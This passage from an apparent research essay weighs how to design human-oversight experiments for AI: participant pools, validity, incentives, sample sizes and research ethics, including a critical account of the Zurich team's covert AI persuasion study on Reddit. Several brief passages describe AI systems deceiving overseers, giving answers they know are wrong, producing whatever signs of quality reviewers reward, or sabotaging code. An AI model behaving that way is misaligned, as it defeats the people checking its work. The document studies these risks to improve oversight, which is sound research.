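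This is the reverse of what List's model usually predicts. When a study is the only way to get a treatment, the people who expect the most from it are the most eager to join. But developers can use AI whether they join or not, so joining only means giving it up some of the time. If G is the value a developer places on having AI for an hour, W is the hourly payment and C is the hourly trouble of taking part, the developer should join a study with even odds only if

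W − C ≥ G/2

METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50. If we ignore the trouble of taking part, the highest G at which a developer would still join would fall from $300 to $100. METR thinks the lower pay contributed to the refusals but that developers' rising expectations of AI were the main cause.

As remedies, METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, which would reduce the problem of withheld tasks but probably lead even more developers to refuse. According to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem than anyone expected*, METR published a survey in May 2026 in which technical employees estimated that AI had made them about twice as valuable to their employers. Answering a survey doesn't require anyone to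 give up AI, but the results rely on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in the 2025 experiment.

Oversight experiments that need an unaided baseline could lose participants who refuse to work without AI. Competitive hobbyists may be less likely to refuse, because chess and trivia players are used to competing without help and lose little by doing so in an experiment. But players who think computer assistance spoils the game might turn down any study that includes it, and researchers would then overestimate how willing the community is to take AI advice.

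### Whether overseers will resemble hobbyists

One reply is that real overseers won't be typical people either. Irving and Askell, for instance, expected developers to select and train their judges. If so, debaters and trivia players don't need to resemble the general public, and the relevance of experiments with them depends on whether employers will select overseers for the traits that make an oversight method work.

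In the invented example, an employer who tests applicants for skill at judging might hire a group that is 90% skilled, and the gain would be 13.8 points, the same as the hobbyists'. An employer who hires on technical qualifications might get a group that is only 30% skilled, and the gain would be 6.6 points, much closer to the crowdworkers' 5.4. So the reply helps only if selection for overseeing AI resembles selection for the hobby. The economists' disputes give some reason to doubt this, since neither playing professional soccer nor holding a grandmaster title reliably predicted how people would behave in a new game.

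If novices catch up as quickly as they did at simplified poker, a short training course may matter more than the hobbies participants already have. List also cites Holzmeister and colleagues, who drew on 86 meta-scientific studies and found that results varied more with design and analysis than with population. But that is an average over many kinds of experiment, and it may not hold for groups as different as grandmasters and crowdworkers.

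Software developers who choose to hand much of their work to AI agents already oversee AI, because they have to check what the agents produce. The most enthusiastic users probably do the most checking, and METR had trouble keeping them in its study. An experiment that forbids AI for half the work may therefore lose many of the people whose oversight matters most. Replacing them with chess or trivia players would not show how these enthusiasts behave.

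## Whether a game resembles overseeing AI

Even if the trivia players were themselves AI overseers, they might behave differently in a match than at work. A realistic trivia tournament can still be a poor imitation of overseeing AI. Whether this matters depends on which features of oversight the game lacks and what researchers want to conclude from it.

### Three kinds of validity

Ecological validity is the extent to which an experiment resembles the situation researchers want to understand. It is easy to confuse with external validity, the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings, and with construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what researchers mean to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists separate threats to external and construct validity. For example, short artificial tasks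 threaten external validity, while a score that rises only because AI makes people's writing more fluent threatens construct validity.

Gor and colleagues held tournaments in which trivia teams had AI teammates. These had high ecological validity for trivia, because experienced players were playing their usual kind of game for prizes. If new teams in another country got similar results, the findings would have external validity among trivia players. But a team's final score would have poor construct validity as a measure of how well it judges AI advice, because the score also depends on how much the players know. The tournaments are also very unlike the work of checking an AI agent's changes to a company's software.

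Researchers often use the term ecological validity loosely. Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, examined 118 engineering papers with the term in the title or abstract. In 81 of them, the main text didn't use the term or didn't define it. Pinson and colleagues prefer narrower terms, such as mundane realism, which is surface resemblance to everyday conditions. They distinguish it from psychological realism, in which the experiment produces the same mental states and processes as the real task. A trivia final probably imitates oversight poorly in both respects. The players are excited and alert, whereas an overseer may spend most of the week approving work that has nothing wrong with it.

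More realism does not guarantee that a result will carry over, as Banaji and Crowder (1989) argued about memory research in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*. According to *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), how participants interpret a laboratory situation matters more than how closely it resembles ordinary life. But greater realism sometimes changes results considerably. Stereotype threat is the idea that people do worse on a test when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. *Unjustified generalization* reports that the effect appears smaller the more closely a study resembles a real high-stakes test.

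In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) advise researchers to name the particular situation they care about instead of appealing to the "real world". They draw on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. An oversight researcher could do this by listing the jobs that overseers do, such as reviewing code or approving an agent's purchases, and drawing tasks from the list. Naming the situation might also have helped the readers of Deception Chess, who had different overseers in mind and so disagreed about whether a beginner's trouble with notation spoiled the game.

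### Games compared with oversight

Several features of oversight probably affect how well people do it. Overseers often have no answer key, because they are judging work that nobody else has checked. Feedback may come late or never, since a flaw in a program can go unnoticed for years. The work is long and varied, and serious errors may be rare but very harmful. Overseers also work for organisations that may press them to approve work quickly.

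The AI may also be deceptive. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, which human reviewers fail to catch. They expect oversight to become harder as AI systems become more capable relative to their overseers, especially when the systems work at great speed and scale. Their plan therefore uses AI to help people oversee very capable systems.

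The table gives a rough judgement of how far four games share these features.

| Feature of oversight | Trivia | Live debate | Chess | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer key | No. Question writers supply the answers. | Partly. Tournament topics have no correct side, but experiments use questions that do. | No. An engine can grade every move. | Partly. Nobody knows the answer yet, but the organisers will. |
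| Slow or absent feedback | No. Players soon hear the answer. | Partly. The verdict is quick, but it shows who was persuasive, not who was right. | No. The result comes within hours. | Yes. It can take months. |
| Long and varied work | Partly. Subjects vary, but questions are short. | Partly. Topics vary, but each debate is short. | No. Games can be long, but the task never changes. | Yes. Subjects vary, and one question can take days of research. |
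| Rare but costly errors | No. Errors are common and cost a few points. | No. A mistake costs one debate at most. | Partly. One blunder can lose a game, but amateurs blunder often. | Partly. Under some scoring rules, one confident error outweighs many good forecasts. |
| Possible deception | No. The AI teammates made honest mistakes. | Yes. One side may argue for a falsehood. | Only if researchers add lying advisers. | Rarely. |
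| Institutional pressure | No | No | No | Rarely. Some professionals have clients to please. |

Forecasting most resembles oversight in its feedback and the kind of work it involves, and debate most resembles it in the possibility of deception. Players face little institutional pressure in any of the games. A trivia player who rejects an AI's answer may lose points, but won't have a manager complaining that the rejection delayed a product.

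Rare errors are hard to reproduce in a game. An AI agent picked at random in the trivia tournaments was wrong about 41% of the time, so players had good reason to stay alert. If the agents had been wrong once in a thousand answers, the 1,440 decisions that Gor and colleagues recorded would have included only one or two AI errors, too few to measure how well people catch them. Players might also have stopped checking.

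A Quizbowl player's sense of when to buzz could also mislead them about when to approve an AI's action, because the stakes differ. A wrong answer loses half as many points as a right one gains, so a player who ignores opponents and bonus questions should risk any answer that is more than one-third likely to be right. An overseer may have to be far more cautious. If approving a harmful action does a thousand times as much damage as approving a useful one does good, the overseer should approve only actions that are at least 99.9% likely to be safe.

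### Kind and wicked learning environments

Games also give players unusually good conditions for learning. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that people develop reliable intuition only when their environment contains cues to what is happening or what will happen next, and when they have enough opportunity to learn those cues, which good feedback makes easier. They agreed on this even though Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions quickly, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong.

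Chess meets both conditions. So do bridge and poker, despite the luck involved, because skilled players learn to recognise good bets. Outside games, experienced nurses could detect life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests did. But in a long study by Philip Tetlock, experts predicted distant political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to history being too complex to predict so far ahead. Most forecasting contests avoid this problem by asking about nearer events.

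Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked", and psychologists call those with quick and accurate feedback "kind". Hogarth's example is a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

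Oversight could be wicked in a less dramatic way. If an overseer approves 100 reports, ten of which contain a serious error, and only two of those errors are ever discovered, the overseer will seem to have been right 98% of the time rather than 90%. If both discovered errors were in clumsily written reports, the overseer may also learn to trust polished ones.

Training can make cues less reliable too, because a model rewarded for approval may learn to produce whatever signs of quality its overseers look for. The trivia players had at least one reliable cue, which was agreement between the two AI agents. When teams changed an answer because both agents agreed on a different one, the new answer was right every time, according to Gor and colleagues. Agreement between two copies of the same model would be weaker evidence, because both might give the same mistaken or deceptive answer.

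Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are often expert at only part of their job. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a programmer who reviews AI-written code could be good at finding accidental bugs but bad at finding sabotage. People's confidence doesn't reliably show which of these skills they have, because it often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is, and a careful lie can be very consistent.

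Overseers need not rely on intuition, because they can run tests, look up sources and ask a second AI system to criticise the first. Debate should also help, by narrowing a dispute to one point that the judge can check. Employers can create feedback by planting errors in the work and telling overseers which ones they missed, although this prepares them only for errors that somebody already knows how to make.

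The argument from feedback gives a reason to doubt that overseers will improve as quickly as the trivia teams seemed to, since those teams kept finding out which agents had been right, but it does not show that overseers will fail. The tournament sessions also lasted only about two hours. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that players might become too trusting after weeks of good experiences with an AI, or might learn to judge it better.

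### Whether skill carries over

The case for recruiting hobbyists would be stronger if practice at a game improved people's judgment elsewhere. Psychologists call it near transfer when a skill carries over to a similar task, and far transfer when it carries over to a very different one. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) summarised research on whether chess lessons, music lessons or working-memory exercises improve children's thinking and schoolwork.

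*Beyond the 64 Squares* also pooled 24 studies of chess lessons, with 5,221 participants in total, and found an apparent average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations. But most of the studies did not give the comparison group another new activity, so the benefit could have come from excitement or raised expectations. In the only chess study that did, the benefit was 0.10. When the comparison group had another activity, the benefit also fell from 0.25 to 0.03 for music and from 0.18 to 0.05 for memory exercises. A trial of more than 4,000 children in England found no effect of chess lessons on mathematics, reading or science, according to The Conversation's *Most people think playing chess makes you smarter*.

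Transfer between similar tasks was much stronger. Memory exercises improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even when the comparison group did another activity. Sala and Gobet think this supports an old theory that skill carries over between two tasks only to the extent that they share elements. If the theory is right, practice at judging debates should help people judge an AI debate more than practice at chess would.

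Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, object that earlier tests of transfer had too little in common with chess. They compared 25 strong players, including seven grandmasters, with 25 psychology students who did not play. On puzzles that involve planning how to move balls between pegs, the chess players solved 98% and the students 72%.

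The chess players also did better on questions with a tempting wrong answer, getting 69% right compared with the students' 25%. In one question, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Resisting a plausible first answer is also useful when checking AI work. But the study cannot show that chess taught the players to do this, since people who already think this way may be more likely to become masters.

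Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. If scores follow a bell curve, the average player does better than about 69% of non-players. Whether chess caused this difference may not matter for recruitment, because a researcher can find able participants at a chess club either way. But the difference is no reason to think that behaviour at the board predicts behaviour in oversight.

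### Human-AI teams beyond trivia

The trivia teams did better with AI than either the players or the agents did alone, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a later analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to find and read newer papers. The results in the table are in standard deviations.

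| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Kind of AI | Mostly older systems that do not generate text or images | Only generative AI |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

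AI usually helps people, but a person working with AI usually does worse than the better of the two would alone. For 2026, the second comparison uses only 171 results because most experiments did not test the AI by itself.

The 2024 analysis found that the results depended a lot on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified about 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. On the reviews, they were right about 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who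 are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

The trivia teams do not fit this pattern, because they beat their AI agents even though the agents were more accurate on average than the players. Each team had two agents and up to three people, who knew different things and could compare several answers. The question writers also targeted known AI weaknesses, and Gor and colleagues warn that failures elsewhere may be less predictable. For an overseer with a single, more knowledgeable AI adviser, the average result is a better guide than the tournament.

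The type of participant made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. This only weakly supports recruiting hobbyists, because the other participants included many kinds of people and the crowdworkers may have done different tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many such differences without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for future experiments.

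Average performance is also an incomplete measure of oversight. An overseer who sometimes overrules a correct AI may still be worth having if they catch the one action that would have caused a disaster. According to the 2024 analysis, doing better than people working alone can be the right goal where safety or the law rules out letting AI act by itself. Neither analysis shows what happens to professionals who check AI work for months, and the 2026 one states that its estimates do not cover lasting effects on learning or skill.

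### The argument from easy cases

A game can provide evidence about oversight without closely resembling it. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that an artificial setting can strengthen a conclusion. Trivia players are motivated, know the subject and soon find out whether they were right, and their AI teammates are not trying to fool them. If a method for checking AI answers fails even with these players, it is unlikely to work for a tired employee facing unfamiliar material and a deceptive AI.

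Failure in a game can be more informative than success. For example, using invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 50% chance of working in real oversight. If it would work there, it has a 95% chance of working in the game. If not, it still has a 60% chance, because the game is easier. Success in the game should then raise the researcher's estimate to only about 61%, while failure should lower it to about 11%.

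This reasoning fails if the game is harder than oversight in some way that affects the method. Trivia players have seconds to decide, and the judges in the first debate experiment had 90 seconds. An overseer might have a day, along with testing tools and help from other AI systems. A method that needs time could therefore fail in the game even if it works in real oversight. If methods that work in real oversight had only a 60% chance of working in the game, the same chance as methods that don't, a failure in the game would leave the estimated chance that the method works in oversight at 50%.

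Experts may also have less to gain from a method. In the 2019 trivia comparison, explanations changed the trivia players' accuracy less than the crowdworkers'. Many overseers will know less than experts do, and a method might help them even if it doesn't help experts.

An experiment can also be too small to detect a real benefit. If a method raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, an experiment that compares 50 independent verdicts made with the method to 50 made without it will show no statistically significant difference about 60% of the time.

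Finally, the AI may have caused the failure. Debate did no better than consultancy when GPT-4 argued before the New York University judges, but it did better a year later when Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters. Anyone who had treated the first result as a failure under easy conditions would have given up on debate too soon.

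## Designing a fair comparison of participant pools

In two experiments, trivia players and crowdworkers had the same computer teammate but different opponents, rewards and amounts of practice. A fair comparison would keep these conditions the same for both pools or vary them deliberately. The choice of pools depends on the task and the research question.

### Matching the pool to the role

| Role | Question | Suitable participants |
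|---|---|---|
| Judge | Does the method help people with no special skill or training? | Crowdworkers whom researchers have not selected for ability |
| Judge | Can the method work for able people who are trying hard? | Hobbyists, or annotators whom researchers have trained |
| Judge | Will the method work for a particular company's overseers? | People whom the company would hire and train for the job |
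| Debater | Can judges resist the most persuasive arguments available? | AI systems |
| Debater | Which dishonest tactics might an honest model never try? | Student debaters |
| Question writer | Where does AI make mistakes that a person could notice? | Experienced trivia writers |
| Unaided baseline | How much does the method add? | The judges themselves, or others from the same pool |
| Expert baseline | How close does the result come to expert supervision? | Professionals, or top hobbyists if they still outperform the AI |

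Taking the unaided baseline from a different participant pool can badly distort the measured effect of a method. Suppose trivia players answer 70% of questions correctly alone and 75% with a new method, while crowdworkers answer 55% correctly alone. Comparing the assisted trivia players with the unaided crowdworkers would make the method seem to add 20 points instead of 5.

The size of the pool matters too. Carro and colleagues had each person judge a single debate, so nothing they learned from one could affect their verdict on another. This works with a pool of hundreds, but a debate team with 12 members would provide only 12 judgments.

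### Separating the pool from the incentive

For a better comparison, researchers would recruit hobbyists and crowdworkers for the same task, such as judging AI debates about new short stories. Half of each pool, chosen at random, would receive flat pay, and the other half would receive pay with ranked prizes. Everyone would judge some questions with a debate and others with only a few quotations from the story. Both pools would have the same interface, instructions and practice, and nobody would face an opponent.

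The two pay schemes should cost the same in total, or an apparent benefit of ranking could come from the extra money. With 50 people working two hours each, researchers could pay everyone $40, or pay everyone $30 and divide $500 among the ten best judges. The ranking should count correct verdicts, since people competing on stated probabilities have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Kaur and colleagues also considered a bonus for being right when the AI is wrong, but decided against it for a study of reliance on AI because it would encourage the behaviour they wanted to observe.

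Little is known about how incentives affect such studies. Only 12 of the 97 papers that Kaur and colleagues reviewed discussed whether payment might have influenced the results. Of the few that varied payment, one found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that higher stakes made no difference to people's trust in a model. Only five discussed how the researchers explained payment to participants. One study promised a bonus to at least the top half of participants, then paid it to everyone. In a community whose members talk to one another, people would probably not believe that promise a second time.

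The following invented accuracy figures show how the design could separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the incentive.

| Group | Without debate | With debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists, flat pay | 66% | 78% | 12 |
| Hobbyists, ranked prizes | 68% | 82% | 14 |
| Crowdworkers, flat pay | 60% | 64% | 4 |
| Crowdworkers, ranked prizes | 64% | 76% | 12 |

Most of the interesting questions concern interactions, which are differences between differences.

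| Question | Comparison | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Does debate help? | Average gain across the four groups | 10.5 points |
| Does the benefit of debate depend on the pool? | Hobbyists' gain minus crowdworkers' gain, under flat pay | 8 points |
| Does the benefit of debate depend on the incentive? | Average gain under ranked prizes minus average gain under flat pay | 5 points |
| Do prizes improve one pool's accuracy more? | Effect of prizes on crowdworkers' overall accuracy minus their effect on hobbyists' | 5 points |
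| Does the incentive explain the difference between pools? | Gap between the pools' gains under flat pay minus the same gap under ranked prizes | 6 points |

In this example, hobbyists gain eight points more than crowdworkers under flat pay but only two points more under ranked prizes. Weak incentives would therefore explain most of the difference between the pools. If the gap had stayed at eight points, knowledge, practice or some other trait would be a more likely explanation. Researchers could not tell which from this experiment, because they can assign people to a pay scheme but not to a hobby. It would help to give everyone the same short test of judging skill beforehand and compare people with similar scores.

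Gains are also hard to compare when the pools start at different levels of accuracy, because which pool benefits more can depend on the measure. If debate takes crowdworkers from 50% to 60% and hobbyists from 90% to 95%, the crowdworkers gain twice as many points. But the hobbyists halve their errors, and their odds of being right rise by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.5 for the crowdworkers. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing questions on which both pools do about equally well without help.

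### How many judgments the experiment needs

For a simple comparison between two methods, each method needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments, where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracy rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the New York University judges' accuracy of 84% in human debates and 74% in consultancies, n is about 7.85 × 0.3268 / 0.01, or 256 judgments per method.

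With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, that experiment had about a 46% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points, even if all the judgments were independent. Small experiments that find a significant difference also tend to overestimate it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that effects in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half as large when other researchers repeat the study. Detecting a true difference of five points, 79% against 74%, would require about 1,125 judgments per method. The guidelines also recommend limiting the risk of a false positive to 0.5% for new claims, which would raise the original 256 judgments per method for a ten-point difference to about 435.

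Detecting an interaction takes many more judgments. Suppose debate raises hobbyists' accuracy from 74% to 84% but leaves crowdworkers at 74%. Detecting that ten-point interaction takes about 559 judgments in each of the four groups, or roughly 2,230 in total, compared with 512 for the simple comparison. This matches the guidelines' rule of thumb that an interaction needs about four times the sample. Detecting the six-point difference between two interactions in the last row of the invented example would take about 28,700 judgments.

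Few researchers could afford that, so most should decide in advance which interaction matters most and plan the experiment around it. For most oversight research, the main question is whether the method's benefit depends on the pool, and an experiment with flat pay alone can answer it. Researchers could add a smaller group with ranked prizes to look for large effects, as long as they don't treat a null result there as evidence that incentives make no difference.

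### Many decisions from few people

These calculations assume that every judgment is independent. But two judgments by the same person usually have more in common than two by different people, because some people are better judges. If each person or team makes m judgments, and r is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the overall average is larger than for independent judgments by a factor of

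1 + (m − 1)r

In the trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, nine teams made 1,440 decisions about AI advice, an average of 160 each. If r is 0.05, the factor is 1 + 159 × 0.05, or 8.95, and the 1,440 decisions provide about as much information as 161 independent ones. The margin of error on the teams' final accuracy of 81.7% grows from two percentage points to six. The main finding still holds, because the teams' accuracy before seeing the advice was only 42.8%. Comparisons between strong and weak teams are much less secure, and Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their study had limited ability to detect individual differences.

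The result is sensitive to r, which is assumed here. The decisions would be equivalent to about 556 independent ones if r were 0.01, but only about 85 if r were 0.10.

Asking more questions would barely have helped. As m grows, the equivalent number of independent judgments approaches the number of teams divided by r, which is 180 for nine teams with r at 0.05. Those teams could not have supplied the equivalent of 256 independent judgments, however many questions they answered. Having people play alone would have helped more. If the 23 players had made the same 1,440 decisions individually, with the same r, their decisions would have been equivalent to about 353 independent ones, but researchers would have learned nothing about how teams discuss AI advice.

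The same limit applies to a comparison of pools. The next table shows how many people researchers would need from each pool to detect a difference between overall accuracy of 84% in one and 74% in the other, again with r at 0.05.

| Judgments per person | People per pool | Judgments per pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 |
| 5 | 62 | 310 |
| 10 | 38 | 380 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 |
| 50 | 18 | 900 |
| Unlimited | 13 | Unlimited |

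A debate team with 12 members is too small a sample, however many debates its members judge. Recruiting from several teams would help, but members of one team may share habits of judgment, so each team is a cluster. Six people from each of ten teams would therefore be better than 60 from one large team.

Repeated measures recover much of the loss in comparisons between methods. If everyone judges half their questions with debate and half without, differences in general ability cancel out, and the factor falls from 1 + (m − 1)r to 1 − r. With 20 judgments per person, it falls from 1.95 to 0.95, so the experiment needs about half as many people. Repeated measures also help show whether the benefit depends on the pool, because researchers can compare each person's gain. Detecting the ten-point interaction would take about 53 people per pool, each judging 20 questions. It would take more if some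 people benefit from debate much more than others, because that variation doesn't cancel out.

Judgments also cluster by question, because some debates are easy for everyone. If 500 people each judge one of the same ten debates, and the correlation between judgments of the same debate is 0.10, the 500 judgments provide only about as much information as 85 independent ones. Researchers therefore need many questions as well as many people. In a crossed design, people from both pools judge every question, half of them with debate and half without, and nobody judges the same question twice. Differences in question difficulty then cancel out when researchers compare methods or pools.

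Carro and colleagues gave up these advantages to avoid contamination between debates. The risk is real, since a judge who has just watched a debater expose a lie may be more suspicious of the next lone consultant. Varying the order of the methods balances this effect on average but does not remove it. With a small community, though, there is little alternative to having each person judge more than once, because one judgment per person would require 256 people per pool even for the simplest comparison.

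### What to report

Readers can judge whether a result applies to other people only if they know who took part. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for AI companies' tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, a company that compares its model with people should report how it chose and recruited them, how well they did, how their test differed from the model's, and how it elicited their performance. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2025) on the common fault of claiming that a model beats the average human without saying how expert the humans were.

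Researchers comparing participant pools should report skill in more detail. A chess rating and a crowdworker's approval rate measure different things, so researchers should also report both pools' scores on the same test. The guidelines for AI trials recommend measuring participants' expertise and experience with AI before assigning them to conditions. They also recommend reporting how strongly results from the same group correlate. This would replace the assumed correlation of 0.05 with a measured one and help others plan their experiments.

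Kaur and colleagues provide a payment template that covers the purpose of the incentive, the hourly base rate, the size of any bonus, the rule for earning it, and the average and median amounts people received. The average and median both matter when there are prizes, because if ten people in a group of 50 share all the money, the average may look generous although the median is zero. Even detailed accounts can contain errors. Gor and colleagues put their question writers' pay at more than $10 an hour in one place and $25 in another. They also give the total prize money for people who built AI agents as $400, but the prizes they list add up to $500.

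Under the guidelines, researchers should set exclusion rules before the experiment, report how many people each rule removed, and repeat the analysis with those people included. A comparison of pools should report these numbers for each pool, since the same rule can affect pools differently. Excluding everyone who answers within ten seconds, for example, might remove careless crowdworkers but also trivia players who know the answer at once.

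Under the guidelines, researchers should also name the population in the title and limit their claims to it. By that standard, "humans" in the title of Carro and colleagues' paper should be "Prolific users". The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

### The secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView

An experiment can have good statistics and still be unacceptable to the people in it. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments there to measure how persuasive the arguments were.

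The draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three kinds of AI reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. For the first kind, the AI received only the post. For the second, it also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, AI models wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best one, and a researcher checked it for harmful content before it went online.

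The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that did not later disappear from the forum. Personalised AI replies won deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those in the community's style 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. The comparison with humans is weaker than the one between the three kinds of AI reply, because people choose which posts to answer. Losing more than half the posts could also have distorted the results if the replies affected which ones disappeared. Deltas also don't measure whether people moved closer to the truth when they changed their minds.

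The draft justifies the secrecy on grounds of ecological validity, since crowdworkers are paid and know that researchers are watching them. But the forum's rules prohibited AI-written comments, and the accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The instructions to the AI that guessed users' characteristics also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, as quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

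The moderators told the community about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university formally warned the lead researcher and told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

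The university soon changed its position. It told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The researchers decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with communities beforehand. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was sending formal legal demands. According to Swissinfo, the project was one of four tests the committee had originally considered, and the only one that used AI bots.

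Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the Zurich team's experiment had harmed the forum because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. Such damage also affects later researchers who need the community's cooperation. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers, especially those who asked first. The moderator objected that the Zurich team had not asked and had manipulated members instead of only observing them.

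### Communities as research partners

A year later, *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar et al., 2026) proposed treating online communities as partners in testing AI models. Researchers would first read a community's rules and guides so that members would not have to explain them. They would then discuss the project in the places where the community already makes decisions, and the community could refuse. Zent and colleagues followed this approach before writing about r/ChangeMyView by asking the forum's moderators to review their plans.

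Some communities already have procedures for researchers. r/AskHistorians and r/ChangeMyView publish guidelines for them, and PRIM&R's *Discussion Guide and Transcript* describes an approval process run by a Reddit community called Indian Country. Other communities are so tired of research that they ban surveys.

The proposal is a position paper illustrated mainly with imagined examples, so it does not show that partnership produces better data. In oversight experiments, members who help design the test may learn the questions or the hypothesis. Researchers could avoid this by discussing the aims, pay and use of data with the whole community while keeping the questions secret. Organisers and active members are also likely to dominate the discussion, so other members may be poorly represented. Their consent does not replace the consent of each person who takes part.

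Zent and colleagues note that online communities rarely permit studies based on deception. Experiments with lying AI advisers may still be possible if participants are told about the lying in advance and can agree to it. The players in Deception Chess knew that some of their advisers would lie, but not which ones. The Reddit users had no chance to agree, and many did not know they were talking to an AI.

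The trivia tournaments were much closer to a partnership. Gor and colleagues explained their goals and design to organisers and players, told participants that they would be working with AI, used no deception, and let people withdraw at any time. They later released the questions, game records, software and analysis, which the community can use for its own tournaments. The released records identify players only by pseudonyms, but in a community this small, someone who attended may still work out who made a particular mistake. Participants should know that before they agree to take part.

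### When prizes can replace wages

The trivia players received no wages, which Gor and colleagues say is normal for Quizbowl. The top three teams in each of the two tournaments won gift cards of $150, $100 and $50, for a total of $600. If each of the 23 players took part in one session of about two hours, the prizes averaged roughly $13 an hour per player, but at least three of the nine teams won nothing.

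This seems fair because the players got a tournament of the kind they might have entered anyway. It is less clearly fair when researchers change the activity to suit themselves. Trivia players and student debaters don't usually judge 20 debates about unfamiliar stories for fun, even with a leaderboard. Zent and colleagues argue that participation is work, and that researchers should pay for it when payment is appropriate, even if participants enjoy it. They also suggest extra rewards for members who use the findings to improve the community's shared resources.

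Offering prizes instead of pay is reasonable when people would enjoy the event even if it were not part of a study, know their chances of winning, and can leave without losing anything they have earned. It is harder to defend if the sessions are long or repetitive, or if a company will use the data to train a product. It is unsuitable for crowdworkers, who take part to earn money and cannot count on winning.

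In an experiment that compares pools, both should therefore receive the same guaranteed wage, with any prizes on top. Paying hobbyists may attract a few people who care less about the game, but if only the crowdworkers were paid, researchers again couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the pool or the incentive. A wage also compensates every judge for the data they provide. The judge who finishes last contributes as much to the estimate as the winner, and most judges would go unpaid if the experiment rewarded only winners.
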